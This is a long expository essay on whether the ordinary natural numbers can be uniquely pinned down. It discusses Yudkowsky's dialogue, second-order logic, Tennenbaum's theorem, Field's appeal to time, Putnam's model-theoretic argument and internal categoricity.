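Steven Landsburg, an economist, raised a related objection to Yudkowsky's account of numbers. Yudkowsky wanted to say which structure the word "numbers" refers to, and relied on Dedekind's theorem to show that second-order axioms pick out only one. But the theorem is about all subsets of a domain, and its proof uses a substantial amount of set theory. Landsburg concluded that Yudkowsky had avoided taking numbers as given only by taking sets as given. He saw no advantage in this, since people studied numbers for thousands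 of years before they studied sets. He also objected to calling second-order logic "logic", a word he reserves for mechanical rules for drawing conclusions from the form of sentences, regardless of their meaning.

In Yudkowsky's defense, the reduction still tells us something. Suppose someone uses very abstract mathematics to construct a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. Anyone who accepts that the set exists must accept that it contains every number. If somebody objected that it contains only "the small numbers", we could reply that they were using "number" for something else. The same notion of "all subsets" helps pin down the real numbers, so taking it as given accounts for more than arithmetic.

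Set theory proves Dedekind's theorem that second-order arithmetic has only one model up to isomorphism, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Because the theorem is provable in ZFC, it is true in every model of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, some of these models satisfy ¬Con(ZFC), and their whole numbers include a nonstandard number that codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. Inside such a model of ZFC, the only model of second-order arithmetic contains extra numbers. They aren't ruled out because the set of standard numbers, which would be a counterexample to induction, is missing from the model of ZFC. Dedekind's theorem shows that the meaning of "all subsets" determines what the numbers are, but it doesn't settle that meaning.

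Yudkowsky's speakers reach the same point. The defender of second-order logic insists that he lives in the set theory that really has all the subsets, and the sceptic replies that everybody says that. The defender concedes that "standard" would be an empty label for a species with no notion of "all properties", but he denies that people lack that notion.

The defender also argues from simplicity. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all true for no common reason. The second-order axiom explains why they are all true, since each is a special case of it. The sceptic answers that one could instead adopt a method of reasoning that gives weight to any infinite list of axioms that a short program can print. This seems to me only a partial answer, because such a method could lead someone to accept the list but would not explain why all the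 axioms on it are true. However, comprehension and the second-order axiom together imply every induction axiom of PA in Henkin models too, so the argument gives us a reason to accept the second-order axiom but not to prefer the full semantics. In the end the defender appeals to physical time instead of sets.

Shapiro defends the full semantics from mathematical practice. Mathematicians speak of "every set of numbers" and understand one another, and he holds that a logician explaining second-order logic may rely on the same understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recommends using second-order set theory to explain what second-order sentences mean. This threatens a regress, since one can then ask what the sentences of that set theory mean. Putnam thought the full semantics would require the mind to have special powers to grasp second-order notions. Button and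 Walsh argue that anyone who uses Dedekind's theorem to explain how we single out the numbers must first exclude the Henkin models, and that the distinction between full and Henkin models already uses abstract mathematical concepts of the kind in question.

A more radical doubt is whether "all subsets" has a single meaning. Hamkins (2011), in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse*, argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe of sets, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some universes and false in others. His main evidence is that set theorists have become very good at constructing such universes. The opposing view is that there is one true universe and the constructions only show how weak our axioms are. Hamkins traces the beginnings of his view to a 1925 paper by von Neumann, who noticed that a set can be finite in one model of set theory and infinite in another.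 If no model were privileged, "finite" would be relative to a model, as "uncountable" is in Skolem's paradox.

But the variety Hamkins describes is weaker evidence about numbers than about sets. Set theorists produce most of these universes by forcing, Paul Cohen's method of enlarging a universe with new sets. Forcing can add new sets of whole numbers, but it never adds a whole number, so every first-order sentence of arithmetic keeps its truth value. Väänänen cites a stronger result by Hugh Woodin, that if certain very large infinite sets exist, forcing cannot change the truth of any second-order sentence about the ordinary numbers either. So one could agree with Hamkins about the continuum hypothesis and still think there is only one structure of ordinary numbers.

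Väänänen thinks the choice between the two semantics matters less than the dispute suggests. He grants that the method seems circular, since to find out whether φ is true of the numbers, we ask whether A → φ is valid, which means checking φ in every model of A, including the numbers themselves. But in normal cases, he says, we can derive A → φ from the axioms of second-order logic without inspecting any models. A mathematician's informal proof can usually be read equally well as reasoning about the intended structure or as a sketch of a formal derivation. He also points to a version of Dedekind's theorem that is derivable and so holds inside each Henkin model. His account describes mathematical practice well, but "normal cases" leaves out sentences like Con(T), which are true in the full semantics but have no derivation.

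### Weaker logics that are strong enough

Excluding the extra numbers does not require quantifying over all subsets. Several logics between first-order and second-order logic can do it with much less.

We can extend first-order logic with a quantifier meaning "there are infinitely many x such that", whose negation means "there are only finitely many". We can then add to PA the axiom that every number has only finitely many numbers below it. This excludes the extra numbers, because each has all the standard numbers below it. The earlier attempt with a symbol Fin failed because a model could interpret Fin in an unintended way. Here the logic itself fixes the meaning of "finitely many", just as it fixes the meaning of "and", so the meaning is the same in every model. Weak second-order logic, whose property variables range only over finite sets, is similar.

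Transitive closure logic has an operator for saying that a chain of steps in a given relation links two things. With successor as the relation, we can say that a chain of steps leads from 0 to every other number. This excludes the extra numbers only if "chain" means a finite chain. We could avoid mentioning finite chains by defining the linking relation as the smallest transitive relation that contains the original one, but "smallest" compares it with all other such relations, which brings back second-order quantification.

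In a logic with infinitely long sentences, we can write

∀x (x = 0 ∨ x = S0 ∨ x = SS0 ∨ …)

where the dots stand for one clause for each standard number. The notion of finitely many steps is now in the dots. If the list also had a clause with a nonstandard number of S's, the sentence would no longer exclude that number. These sentences can describe a great deal more than arithmetic. Dana Scott proved that for each countable structure in a countable language, one of them singles it out among countable structures.

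The ω-rule keeps sentences finite but allows proofs with infinitely many premises. It lets us infer ∀x φ(x) from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. PA with the ω-rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic. The proofs build up from simple sentences to complex ones. If ∀x φ(x) is true, then each φ(n) is true and already has a proof, and the rule combines these proofs. But true arithmetic has nonstandard models, so proving all of it doesn't exclude the extra numbers. To do that, we have to require that the rule preserve truth for any new predicate we might add to the language. If the new predicate means "is standard", then in a nonstandard model every premise is true and the conclusion is false. The rule has one premise for each ordinary number, so we must already know which numbers are ordinary to tell whether all the premises are present.

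These logics presuppose less than the full semantics does. For example, whether a sentence with the "infinitely many" quantifier is true in a given structure does not depend on the continuum hypothesis. Quine's charge therefore has less force against them, but Landsburg's has more, because they take the notion "finite" as given, which is almost exactly what the axioms were supposed to explain.

### Lindström's theorem

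None of these logics is compact, since each has a theory that is true of the ordinary numbers and excludes any number larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lindström's theorem shows that no logic more expressive than first-order logic can have both compactness and the downward Löwenheim–Skolem property. The theorem assumes that the logic has the usual connectives and quantifiers, never distinguishes isomorphic structures, and meets a few technical conditions.

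The proof combines two ideas from earlier sections, extra numbers and Cantor's back-and-forth argument. Suppose a logic has both properties and also a sentence φ that is not equivalent to any first-order sentence. Then for each n, there are two structures so alike that we can carry on the back-and-forth matching for n steps, whichever objects we have to match, even though φ is true in one and false in the other. We can describe such a pair, with its matchings and n, in the logic itself. By compactness, some pair fits this description with an extra number as n. By the Löwenheim–Skolem property, we can take both structures to be countable. We can now carry on the matching forever, since repeatedly subtracting 1 from an extra number never leads to 0. Because the structures are countable, we can eventually match every object this way, so they are isomorphic. But then φ can't be true in one and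 false in the other, which is a contradiction.

A second version of the theorem concerns proofs. If a logic has the downward Löwenheim–Skolem property and a program can list its valid sentences, then the logic is again no more expressive than first-order logic, given some conditions on how programs handle its sentences.

Some logics go beyond first-order logic and still have a complete proof system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the logic with a quantifier for "there are uncountably many". This logic lacks the Löwenheim–Skolem property, because "there are uncountably many objects" has no countable model. But it still has compactness for countable theories, and no logic with that property can exclude the extra numbers.

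### Does settling every sentence pin down the structure?

The first-order successor theory settles every sentence of its language but has non-isomorphic models. In second-order logic, it is less clear whether a theory can be complete without being categorical. A second-order theory is complete if every second-order sentence has the same truth value in all its models. Every categorical theory is complete. Abraham Fraenkel asked in 1928 whether the converse holds, and Rudolf Carnap claimed to have proved that it does, but his proof contained an error.

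The converse is false for infinite lists of axioms, which can settle every second-order sentence without pinning down a single model. Saarinen, Väänänen and Woodin (2024) give a counting argument for this in *On the categoricity of complete second order theories*. There are only as many second-order theories of bare sets, which have no relations except equality, as there are real numbers. There are more infinite sizes than that, so two sets of different sizes must satisfy exactly the same sentences. This argument does not carry over to finite lists, for which the answer depends on which sets exist.

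Robert Solovay showed in 2006 that the answer is yes if every set is constructible. This is an axiom, consistent with ZFC if ZFC is consistent, under which one can build all sets in stages, at each stage admitting only sets that a formula defines from earlier ones. The argument has two steps. Let φ be a complete second-order sentence:

- All models of φ have the same size. If one were larger than the smallest, it would satisfy the sentence "some smaller part of the domain, with suitable relations, is a model of φ". The smallest model does not satisfy that sentence, but models of φ agree on every sentence.
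- Constructible sets come in a definable order, so one model of φ comes first. It satisfies the sentence "this structure is isomorphic to the first model of φ". Since the models agree, they all satisfy it, and so they are all isomorphic.

Solovay also showed that the answer can be no. After forcing adds enough new sets of whole numbers to the constructible universe, some complete finitely axiomatized theory with a countable model is not categorical. So ZFC, if consistent, cannot settle the question.

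An earlier construction by Miklós Ajtai, which Väänänen describes, gives two structures that satisfy the same second-order sentences but are not isomorphic. Let G be a set of whole numbers that forcing has added to the constructible universe. The first structure consists of the whole numbers in order, together with every set that differs from G in only finitely many members. The second is built the same way from the complement of G. An isomorphism would have to match each number with itself, and so each set with itself, but the two structures have no sets in common. Yet any second-order sentence true of the first structure follows from a finite amount of information about which numbers are in G. We can make the complement fit this information by changing finitely many of its members without changing the second structure, so the sentence is true there too.

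Saarinen and colleagues proved that, under projective determinacy, every complete finitely axiomatized theory with a countable model is categorical. Projective determinacy is an assumption about infinite games that follows from the existence of certain very large infinite sets. The proof resembles Solovay's, except that determinacy supplies the definable way of choosing one model. The result does not extend to all complete theories whose axioms a program can list. Under the same assumption, Saarinen and colleagues also found such a theory with as many non-isomorphic countable models as there are real numbers.

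For uncountable models, no such assumption is likely to help. Forcing can extend any universe of sets to one in which some complete, finitely axiomatized theory has non-isomorphic models of the smallest uncountable size. Saarinen and colleagues conclude that even axioms stating that very large infinite sets exist cannot imply that every such theory is categorical.

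## Can computation or physical time single out the ordinary numbers?

People who learn arithmetic learn to count, add and multiply, as well as to accept sentences. A theorem that Stanley Tennenbaum presented in 1959 suggests that these abilities might settle what the first-order axioms leave open, without any appeal to "all subsets".

### Tennenbaum's theorem

We can label the objects of any countable model of PA with the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The labels need not follow the model's own order, so the label 7 may belong to an extra number. Addition in the model then becomes a function ⊕ that takes two labels and gives a third. Tennenbaum's theorem is that if the model is nonstandard, no program computes ⊕, whichever labels we choose, and none computes the model's multiplication. Since we cannot label an uncountable model in this way, the ordinary numbers are, up to isomorphism,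 the only model of PA with computable addition.

The order is different. All countable nonstandard models have the same order, ℕ + ℚℤ, and with well-chosen labels a program can compute it.

*Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Smith, 2014) gives a proof that starts with two sets of programs. Number all programs 0, 1, 2, ... and run each one with its own number as input. Let A contain the programs that halt with output 0, and B those that halt with output 1. No program can separate A from B by deciding membership in a set that contains all of A and none of B. Suppose program number s did this for a set S, always halting, with output 1 for members of S and 0 for everything else. If it outputs 1 when run on s, then s is in both S and B, but S contains nothing from B. If it outputs 0, then s is in A but not in S, although S contains all of A.

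The next step finds a separating set inside any nonstandard model M. For each standard number k, no program numbered below k outputs both 0 and 1 on its own number within k steps. We can check this by calculation, so it is true in M. By overspill, it is also true in M when some extra number e replaces k. Let X be the set of standard numbers n such that, in M, program n outputs 0 on its own number within e steps.

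- X contains all of A. A program in A outputs 0 after some standard number of steps, which is also true in M, and every standard number is below e.
- X contains nothing from B. A program in B outputs 1 within e steps in M, so it does not also output 0 within e steps.

X therefore separates A from B, so no program can decide which numbers are in X.

A single element of M codes this set. We number the primes from zero, so 2 is prime number 0 and 3 is prime number 1. PA proves that for every k there is a number m such that, for each n below k, prime number n divides m exactly when program n outputs 0 on its own number within k steps. The product of the relevant primes is one such m. Taking k to be e gives an element c of M such that n is in X exactly when prime number n divides c in M.

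Now suppose that some program computes ⊕. We can write the labels of c and of M's 1 into a new program that decides membership in X. To decide whether 0 is in X, the new program checks whether 2 divides c. PA proves that every number is either d + d or d + d + 1 for some d, and never both. The program tries each label as d, computing both sums, until one of them is c. This search always ends, because M contains a suitable d. To decide whether 1 is in X, the program searches for c among the sums d + d + d, d + d + d + 1 and d + d + d + 1 + 1, and it handles larger primes the same way. But no program can decide membership in X, so no program computes ⊕. A similar argument works for multiplication.

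Smith explains why the proof can't simply let c code the set of all programs that halt, even though no program can decide that set either. A program that runs forever may "halt" in M after an extra number of steps, so c would code the programs that halt in M rather than those that really halt. Using A and B avoids this problem because any programs in X that run forever belong to neither A nor B, so X still separates the two sets.

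### The argument from our ability to add

Benacerraf suggested in 1965 that any objects could serve as the numbers if they were ordered like 0, 1, 2, ... and their order was computable. He later dropped the computability condition. Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, drop the ordering condition instead, because "ordered like 0, 1, 2, ..." already uses the idea that needs explaining. They keep computability and extend it to addition and multiplication. Numbers are things we calculate with, they argue, so objects whose sums we could not work out even in principle would not be numbers. By Tennenbaum's theorem, anyone who accepts PA and can add is then talking about a structure isomorphic to the standard numbers.

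This requires less of a speaker than second-order logic does, since someone can add without any notion of an arbitrary set of numbers. But computable addition alone is not enough. Heck's model of Robinson arithmetic, with Augustus Caesar as an extra number, has computable addition and multiplication, because nearly every calculation involving Caesar gives Caesar. The argument therefore needs some induction, though much less than PA has. Kenneth McAloon showed in 1982 that it works with induction restricted to formulas whose "all" and "some" range only up to a limit.

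Programs and people compute with symbols, so one might require that every object in the intended model have a symbol and that addition be computable on the symbols. But to check that every object has a symbol, we would already need a way to exclude objects that no standard numeral names. Halbach and Horsten conclude that the intended models are themselves systems of notation, such as the Arabic or Roman numerals, with computable operations that satisfy the axioms.

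This excludes some structures that are isomorphic to the numbers. In *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, Leon Horsten imagines an infinite collection of physical objects in random order, with a star as 0 and some mud as 1. The collection has the right structure, but nobody could use it to do addition. The argument does not extend to the real numbers or to sets, for which Halbach and Horsten know of no comparable theorem. They think this may be appropriate, since we seem to know better what we are talking about in arithmetic than in set theory.

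### Does "computable" already mean "finite"?

A function is computable if a program gives its value after finitely many steps. Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, object that anyone who wonders how we grasp "finite" will wonder equally how we grasp "computable". They compare the argument from addition with a much simpler one. If every object in a model of PA has only finitely many objects below it, the model is isomorphic to the standard numbers. We learn to count backwards and see that counting down from any number comes to an end, so we must mean the standard numbers. This would not help someone puzzled about "finite", and Button and Smith think the argument from addition fails for the same reason.

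Models of set theory illustrate the problem, as they did for Dedekind's theorem. Tennenbaum's theorem is also true in models of ZFC whose whole numbers include extra ones. Inside such a model, adding these numbers counts as computable, because the number of steps in a "computation" there can be one of the extra numbers. Walter Dean explored the argument from addition in 2002 but later rejected it. In *Models and Computability* (2014), he argues that Tennenbaum's theorem does not fix what number words refer to, and suggests instead that parts of our vocabulary for computation are relative to a model.

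Halbach and Horsten expected the charge of circularity. They distinguish the mathematical definition of "computable" from the practical notion of following instructions for manipulating symbols, which people can grasp without any number theory. To apply Tennenbaum's theorem to the practical notion, they assume Church's thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever people can compute by following such instructions.

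Button and Smith reply that our practice covers only sums small enough for us to finish. Saying that we could add any two numbers "in principle" means that we could do so given enough time, where "enough" means any finite amount. They give the same answer to a version of the argument that Dean had considered, based on polynomial-time computations. A computation runs in polynomial time if it takes at most c × nᵏ steps on an input of length n, with c and k fixed. This definition has its usual meaning only if c, k and n are standard numbers.

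Horsten replies that this objection mistakes the question. He takes it for granted that people refer to the standard numbers, and he wants to explain how they came to do so, not to convince a sceptic. The explanation may use the word "finite" as long as the people it describes don't need the concept. A child who learns to add only has to master the method. The world ensures that it ends after finitely many steps, without her asserting that it does. Because her ability is not an axiom, it can't be reinterpreted in the way that Putnam said any added theory could be. Carrara, Martino and Plebani (2016) describe the two parts of this account as know-that (accepting the axioms) and know-how (using the method).

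Horsten answers the charge of circularity but leaves open what it is to have mastered addition for all numbers, since a child is taught, and will ever do, only finitely many sums. He compares this problem to the puzzle about following rules in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein and sets it aside. Button and Smith deny that the two problems are the same. Kripke imagines someone whose past sums are all correct but who will answer 5 when asked to add two sufficiently large numbers. Someone who meant a nonstandard model would add all ordinary numbers correctly, and might even agree with us about every first-order sentence of arithmetic, so no mistake in arithmetic would reveal the difference.

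Øystein Linnebo asked Horsten why he did not appeal to counting, if abilities can fix meaning. Our ability to count up to every number would exclude the extra numbers without Tennenbaum's theorem, because nobody could count up to an extra number, at least if each step takes some minimum time and moments are ordered like the real numbers. Horsten answers that a child does not learn that there are no other numbers just by learning to count. Her teacher could add "and those are all the numbers there are", but to understand this fully she would already need the concept of a standard number, whereas the instructions for addition cover any two numbers from the start. This difference probably does not justify relying on addition rather than counting, since "any two numbers" also generalizes over everything that the child calls a number. If she can learn to add any two numbers without the concept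 of finiteness, it is unclear why she could not learn in the same way that she can count up to any number.

### Finite models with contradictions

Maia (2019), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic*, argues that even if we understand "computable", the test lets in the wrong structures. His examples use LP, a logic in which a sentence can be both true and false. We get a small model of this kind by merging all the ordinary numbers from 10 upwards into one object. The sentence 10 = 11 becomes true, because both numerals now name the same object, but it also stays false, because they named different numbers before. Every sentence that was true of the ordinary numbers is still true, though some are now false as well, so the result is a model of PA in the sense of LP. It has only eleven objects, so a program can easily compute its addition table.

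Maia concludes that anyone who relies on the axioms and computable addition must count some inconsistent models as intended. We cannot exclude the model above by asserting that there are at least a hundred numbers, because that statement is both true and false in the model. Our use of numerals does exclude it, because we treat 10 and 11 differently, but that use would not exclude a model that merged only numbers too large for anyone to write down.

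The natural reply is that someone who asserts 10 ≠ 11 means to rule out 10 = 11, so the merged model misinterprets "not". Horsten assumes that logical words keep their usual meanings, though he admits that this needs an argument. On that assumption, Maia's models do not undermine the argument, but they do show that it needs a settled meaning for "not" as well as the axioms and the ability to add.

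### A machine that searches for a contradiction

The defender of second-order logic in Yudkowsky's dialogue *Second-Order Logic* appeals to observation. Suppose we build a machine like the earlier one for ZFC, but searching for a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, this machine halts only in some nonstandard models. The defender predicts that nobody will ever see it halt, because we experience only standard times. He notes that this prediction is falsifiable, since the machine could halt tomorrow.

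The sceptic replies that the same prediction follows from first-order set theory, which proves that PA is consistent. The defender then raises the corresponding machine for set theory. To predict that this machine keeps running, the sceptic would need a stronger theory, and then a still stronger one for that theory's machine. The defender suspects that the sceptic expects each machine to keep running because he, too, assumes that only standard times occur.

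Watching such machines cannot tell us whether time has a nonstandard structure, though people may well think about them this way. All models of PA give the same results for calculations with ordinary numbers, and so for everything we could observe at an ordinary step. They differ only about what happens after all of those steps. If we saw the machine halt and could check the proof it had found, we would conclude that PA was inconsistent, not that we had reached a nonstandard time. The sceptic makes the related point that we cannot directly see global properties of time, such as whether it is connected.

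### Field's assumption about time

Franzen (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, sets out and criticizes a more precise proposal by the philosopher Hartry Field. Field assumes that if a sequence of events has a first and a last member, and any two events are at least one second apart, then the sequence can have any finite length but is never infinite. Without the one-second gap, infinitely many events could fit into a minute, at half a minute, three quarters, seven eighths and so on.

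If the assumption is true, we can explain "finitely many" without using the word "finite". There are finitely many things of some kind exactly when we can assign each of them a different event from a set that has an earliest and a latest member and in which any two events are at least one second apart.

To see how this excludes extra numbers, consider a model of set theory plus Field's assumption in which "event", "earlier" and "second" keep their real meanings. Suppose that, according to the model, an extra number has only finitely many numbers below it, although there are really infinitely many. The model would then assign a different real event to each of those numbers, and the events would have a first and a last member and be at least a second apart. If the assumption is true, no infinite set of events like this exists. So the model cannot misinterpret "finitely many", however it interprets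 "set" and "number".

Franzen accepts this reasoning but denies that it would persuade anyone who thinks "finite" is indeterminate. Field's assumption mentions finite sequences of events, which are no clearer than finite collections of numbers. If the assumption is true on a given reading of "finite", the conclusion follows only on that reading. In his reply, *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"* (1998), Field agrees that his argument would not move someone already convinced of the indeterminacy. He was writing for people who believe that "finite" is determinate but cannot see how it could be, since the sentences we accept seem to fix its meaning, and those sentences have nonstandard models. Like Horsten, he offers an explanation that depends partly on what the world is like.

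The explanation still requires physical words to have determinate meanings. We can point to events and compare clocks only over short stretches of time, and a first-order theory of time as a whole has nonstandard models just as PA does. A sceptic can therefore ask what makes "earlier" and "one second apart" mean the right thing across all of time. In *Physical Possibility and Determinate Number Theory*, Berry observes that philosophers now take such worries seriously for mathematics but not for ordinary physical objects and the sciences. She argues that, under mild assumptions, determinate reference to physical possibility is enough to exclude nonstandard interpretations of our talk about numbers. This makes it hard to be sceptical about numbers alone, but it does not answer someone who is also sceptical about physical language.

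### What if the universe is finite?

Field's assumption is false if time ends or events run out. If the longest sequence of suitably spaced events had N members, a collection of N + 1 things would count as infinite by his criterion. Talking about possible events instead of actual ones would help if the laws of physics allow sequences of every finite length. If the laws impose a limit, we can still talk about what an ideal machine could do. But Putnam, in a passage that Maia quotes, objects that such talk belongs to mathematics and so cannot fix how we interpret mathematics.

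The sceptic in *Second-Order Logic* also suggests that the universe may allow only a limited amount of computation before it runs down, and that first-order axioms could describe a limited stretch of time. The defender replies that nobody knows for certain that this limit exists, and that he would not want to build an AI that assumed it did. He adds that creatures might evolve in an infinite world, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by simple rules, and that they would have the same debates about mathematics. This last reply is persuasive, but it counts against using time to explain what "finite" means. If creatures in a short-lived universe and an endless one can mean the same thing by "finite", the word does not get its meaning from how much time they have.

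Field accepts that his empirical assumptions could be wrong. In *Simpson query* (1998), he describes View W, for "weird". On this view, every sentence that our mathematics leaves undecided is indeterminate, including those of the form "every number passes this check". If Goldbach's conjecture were undecided, it would still be true or false by classical logic, but neither determinately true nor determinately false. Our mathematics would not even be determinately consistent. Field finds this view not at all attractive, but he thinks it is coherent and that there is a strong case for it unless someone can explain what makes "finite" determinate.

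## How can anyone mean the ordinary numbers?

In *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam argued that if a common view of how words get their meaning is right, no explanation of the kind Field wants can succeed. His examples come from set theory and physics, but the argument also applies to numbers.

### The argument from models

Applied to numbers, it has five premises:

1. People have no special mental power of grasping mathematical objects, so only their use of language can fix what "number" means.
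2. Use restricts the interpretation of a language in two ways. An acceptable interpretation must make true the sentences that speakers accept, or would accept in the long run (theoretical constraints), and it must fit what they observe and measure (operational constraints).
3. Some structure with extra numbers satisfies all of these constraints.
4. Anything else that someone offers to fix the interpretation is "just more theory", that is, more sentences, which have unintended models too.
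5. The candidate structures exist independently of our descriptions, and a speaker means the ordinary numbers only if something selects that structure from among the candidates.

If all five are true, nobody means the ordinary numbers.

Putnam's construction supports premise 3. He imagines an ideal scientific theory with a name for every observable thing and event. Since the theory is consistent, it has a model. We can replace the objects that these names stand for in the model with the actual things and events, so that the model fits every observation. By the usual compactness argument, we can choose the model so that it also contains extra numbers.

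Acceptable models can differ in which sentences are true, so the extra numbers may not be harmless. Putnam's main example is the axiom that every set is constructible, which Gödel came to think was false. Putnam proved that for any countable collection of real numbers, set theory with this axiom has a model containing it. The collection can encode the result of every measurement anyone could make. Such a model satisfies the usual axioms and fits all possible data, so Putnam asks what it could mean to say that the constructibility axiom is false "in reality".

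This theorem doesn't affect arithmetic, because the models it provides contain only ordinary whole numbers. But Putnam also doubts that people could ever arrive at a complete set of axioms, since no program could list one. If he is right, there will always be some arithmetical sentence that is true in some acceptable models and false in others.

According to PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, much of the later debate concerns premise 4. Putnam uses it against the proposal that causal links fix reference, since the word "cause" itself needs an interpretation. The reply that the links themselves fix reference, whatever we say about them, is plausible for "cat", but Button and Walsh point out that it is much less obvious what could fix the reference of "27". Horsten's appeal to our ability to add and Field's appeal to time are two attempts to explain this. Both deny premise 4, because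 an ability or a physical fact is not a sentence and so has no unintended models.

Platonists such as Gödel deny premise 1. Putnam finds their appeal to a special faculty unhelpful, and asks what process in the brain could count as perceiving one mathematical object rather than another. L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, also denied that language fixes what we mean by "number". Van Atten (2015) explains in *Intuition, iteration, induction* that Brouwer based arithmetic on the experience of one moment giving way to the next while memory retains it. Brouwer saw induction as an act of construction rather than an axiom about all properties. A sceptic will ask what in the experience of a few moments rules out an infinitely long series of them, and Brouwer seems able to answer only by appealing to the kind of mental power that premise 1 excludes.

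### Understanding without models

Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that nobody means anything, and he blamed premise 5. He objected that we first describe everything about how people use their language and then ask which interpretation it has, as if a language in full use could still lack one. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can", he writes. On his alternative, understanding a mathematical sentence means knowing what would verify it, such as a proof, and models play no part. Someone who understands arithmetic can then describe nonstandard models and recognize from the descriptions that they are unintended.

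Putnam credits this approach to the philosopher Michael Dummett, who had made a related point about numbers in a 1963 article on Gödel's theorem. Having the standard model in mind cannot explain how we came to understand "number". We can think of a model only through a description, and any description of the standard model uses "natural number", "finite" or a stronger notion such as "set", so we must already understand "number" to follow it. Once we can talk about models of arithmetic, we can still truly say that exactly one of them is standard, up to isomorphism.

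Dummett's point is a problem for both sides. The believer cannot cite the standard model to explain what she means. The sceptic also cannot fairly ask her to pick it out from a range of models, because describing the range already requires the notion she supposedly lacks.

The drawback of this answer is that it makes truth harder to separate from proof. Putnam accepts that there will be "soft facts", which depend partly on people's interests and decisions, and suggests that the axiom about constructible sets may be one. This is harder to accept for a sentence like Con(PA). If PA is consistent, no search will turn up a contradiction, and most people would say this is true whether or not anyone can verify it.

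### Induction without a fixed vocabulary

The philosophers Charles Parsons and Vann McGee can be read as challenging premise 2. That premise treats what people accept as a fixed set of sentences in a fixed language, and compactness applies to any such first-order set. But nobody learns induction as a list of approved formulas. Berry's *Σ01 Soundness isn't Enough* gives an example of induction about books. If some book has 0 pages, and whenever some book has n pages some book has n + 1, then for every number there is a book with that many pages. People's induction rule is open-ended, in that someone who learns a new word tomorrow will apply the rule to that word too, without thinking of this as adding an axiom.

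If she learned a word W that was true of exactly the standard numbers, her rule would apply to W and exclude any extra numbers, as the second-order axiom does. But it is unclear whether she could ever learn such a word. If we add W to her language with any first-order axioms, the enlarged theory still has models in which W is true of extra numbers, just as Fin was. At each stage, the sceptic has an unintended model of everything she accepts. A defender of the open-ended rule must therefore say that the rule covers every word she could learn, and explain what "could" means.

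If any set of numbers could be the meaning of a word, the open-ended induction rule amounts to the second-order axiom. Button and Walsh make this point about a logic that drops "for every property P" from the front of the axiom but still lets P stand for any subset, a change they regard as merely notational. If the rule covers only words that people could really come to use, it excludes the extra numbers only if one of those words separates them from the ordinary ones, and the sceptic doubts that any does. So open-endedness shows that people accept more than PA, but not that they accept enough to exclude the extra numbers.

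As van Atten reports, Parsons takes the basic objects of arithmetic to be strings of strokes. He thinks we can see that one more stroke can always be added, because we can imagine an arbitrary string the way we imagine a crowd at a baseball game, without imagining an exact number of people. He doesn't claim that we can see the validity of induction in the same way, because induction concerns all predicates of strings, and he thinks predicates are not objects we can perceive or imagine.

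Berry argues against indeterminacy by applying induction to statements that contain physical words. Suppose Alice adds a sentence φ to arithmetic and Bob adds ¬φ, and both speak truly about what they call numbers. The ordinary numbers cannot satisfy both sentences, so at least one of them, say Alice, must be describing a model with extra numbers. Now suppose the Roman Empire returns and there is an endless line of emperors, one for each ordinary number. "There is an nth emperor" is true of Alice's first number, and whenever it is true of a number, it is true of the next, but it is not true of her extra numbers. If "emperor" keeps its usual meaning, this makes one of her induction axioms false.

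So if we knew that Alice and Bob were both right, we could conclude without any observation that no such line of emperors will ever exist. Berry objects that a philosophy of mathematics should not have this consequence. Unlike Field's proposal, the argument doesn't depend on what time is actually like. But it assumes that a model can represent the truth values of Alice's sentences while keeping the meanings of physical words fixed, so it has no force against a sceptic who thinks that "emperor" is equally open to reinterpretation.

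### Matching two number systems

Open-ended induction also lets two people compare their numbers. Parsons imagines Kurt and Michael, who each do arithmetic and wonder whether they are doing the same thing. If each can learn the other's vocabulary, they can prove that their numbers match. Logicians call this kind of result internal categoricity.

Väänänen has developed a version that needs only first-order logic. We put Kurt's symbols 0, S, +, × and Michael's symbols 0\*, S\*, +\*, ×\* into one language. To keep things simple, suppose that both men count every object in the domain as a number. Each accepts PA for his own symbols, and each applies induction to formulas that contain both sets of symbols. Say that x matches y if some sequence starts at 0\*, takes S\* at each step, and arrives at y after x steps, where Kurt's arithmetic does the counting. By Gödel's method, one of Kurt's numbers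 can code the sequence, so a formula can express "x matches y". The proof then runs like Dedekind's, except that each step uses induction for one particular formula:

- Every x matches exactly one y, and different x's match different y's. Kurt's induction shows this, applied to formulas that contain Michael's S\*.
- Every y has a match. 0\* has one, and if x matches y, then Sx matches S\*y. Michael's induction, applied to a formula that contains Kurt's symbols, gives the result for every y.

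The matching also respects addition and multiplication. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, reports from work by Penelope Maddy and Väänänen that if the two men's numbers form separate domains, the proof also needs a background arithmetic that covers both, so that its numbers can code the matching.

In second-order logic the proof needs no coding, and Väänänen and Tong Wang published a simple version in 2015. As Button and Walsh explain, Parsons writes the axioms as a single formula, with variables in place of "is a number", "zero" and "successor". The theorem is then one second-order sentence stating that, for any two systems satisfying the formula, some relation matches them.

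Although the proofs are very similar, Dedekind's theorem is about axioms and all their full models, while the internal theorem mentions no axioms, models or truth. The internal theorem follows from the ordinary rules of second-order proof, so it is also true on Henkin semantics, where it shows that any two number systems within one Henkin model match. *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (2026) points out that the internal theorem implies the classical one, because a full model leaves out no subset or relation. The paper credits Andrzej Mostowski with an early version of the idea.

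### What the matching leaves open

Suppose Kurt asserts Con(PA) of his numbers and Michael asserts ¬Con(PA) of his. They cannot both be right, because the matching preserves addition and multiplication, so the same arithmetical sentences are true of both systems. Michael can avoid this conclusion only by refusing to apply induction to words he learned from Kurt. He would then have to say that 0\* has a match, and that the successor of any number with a match also has one, but that some numbers have none.

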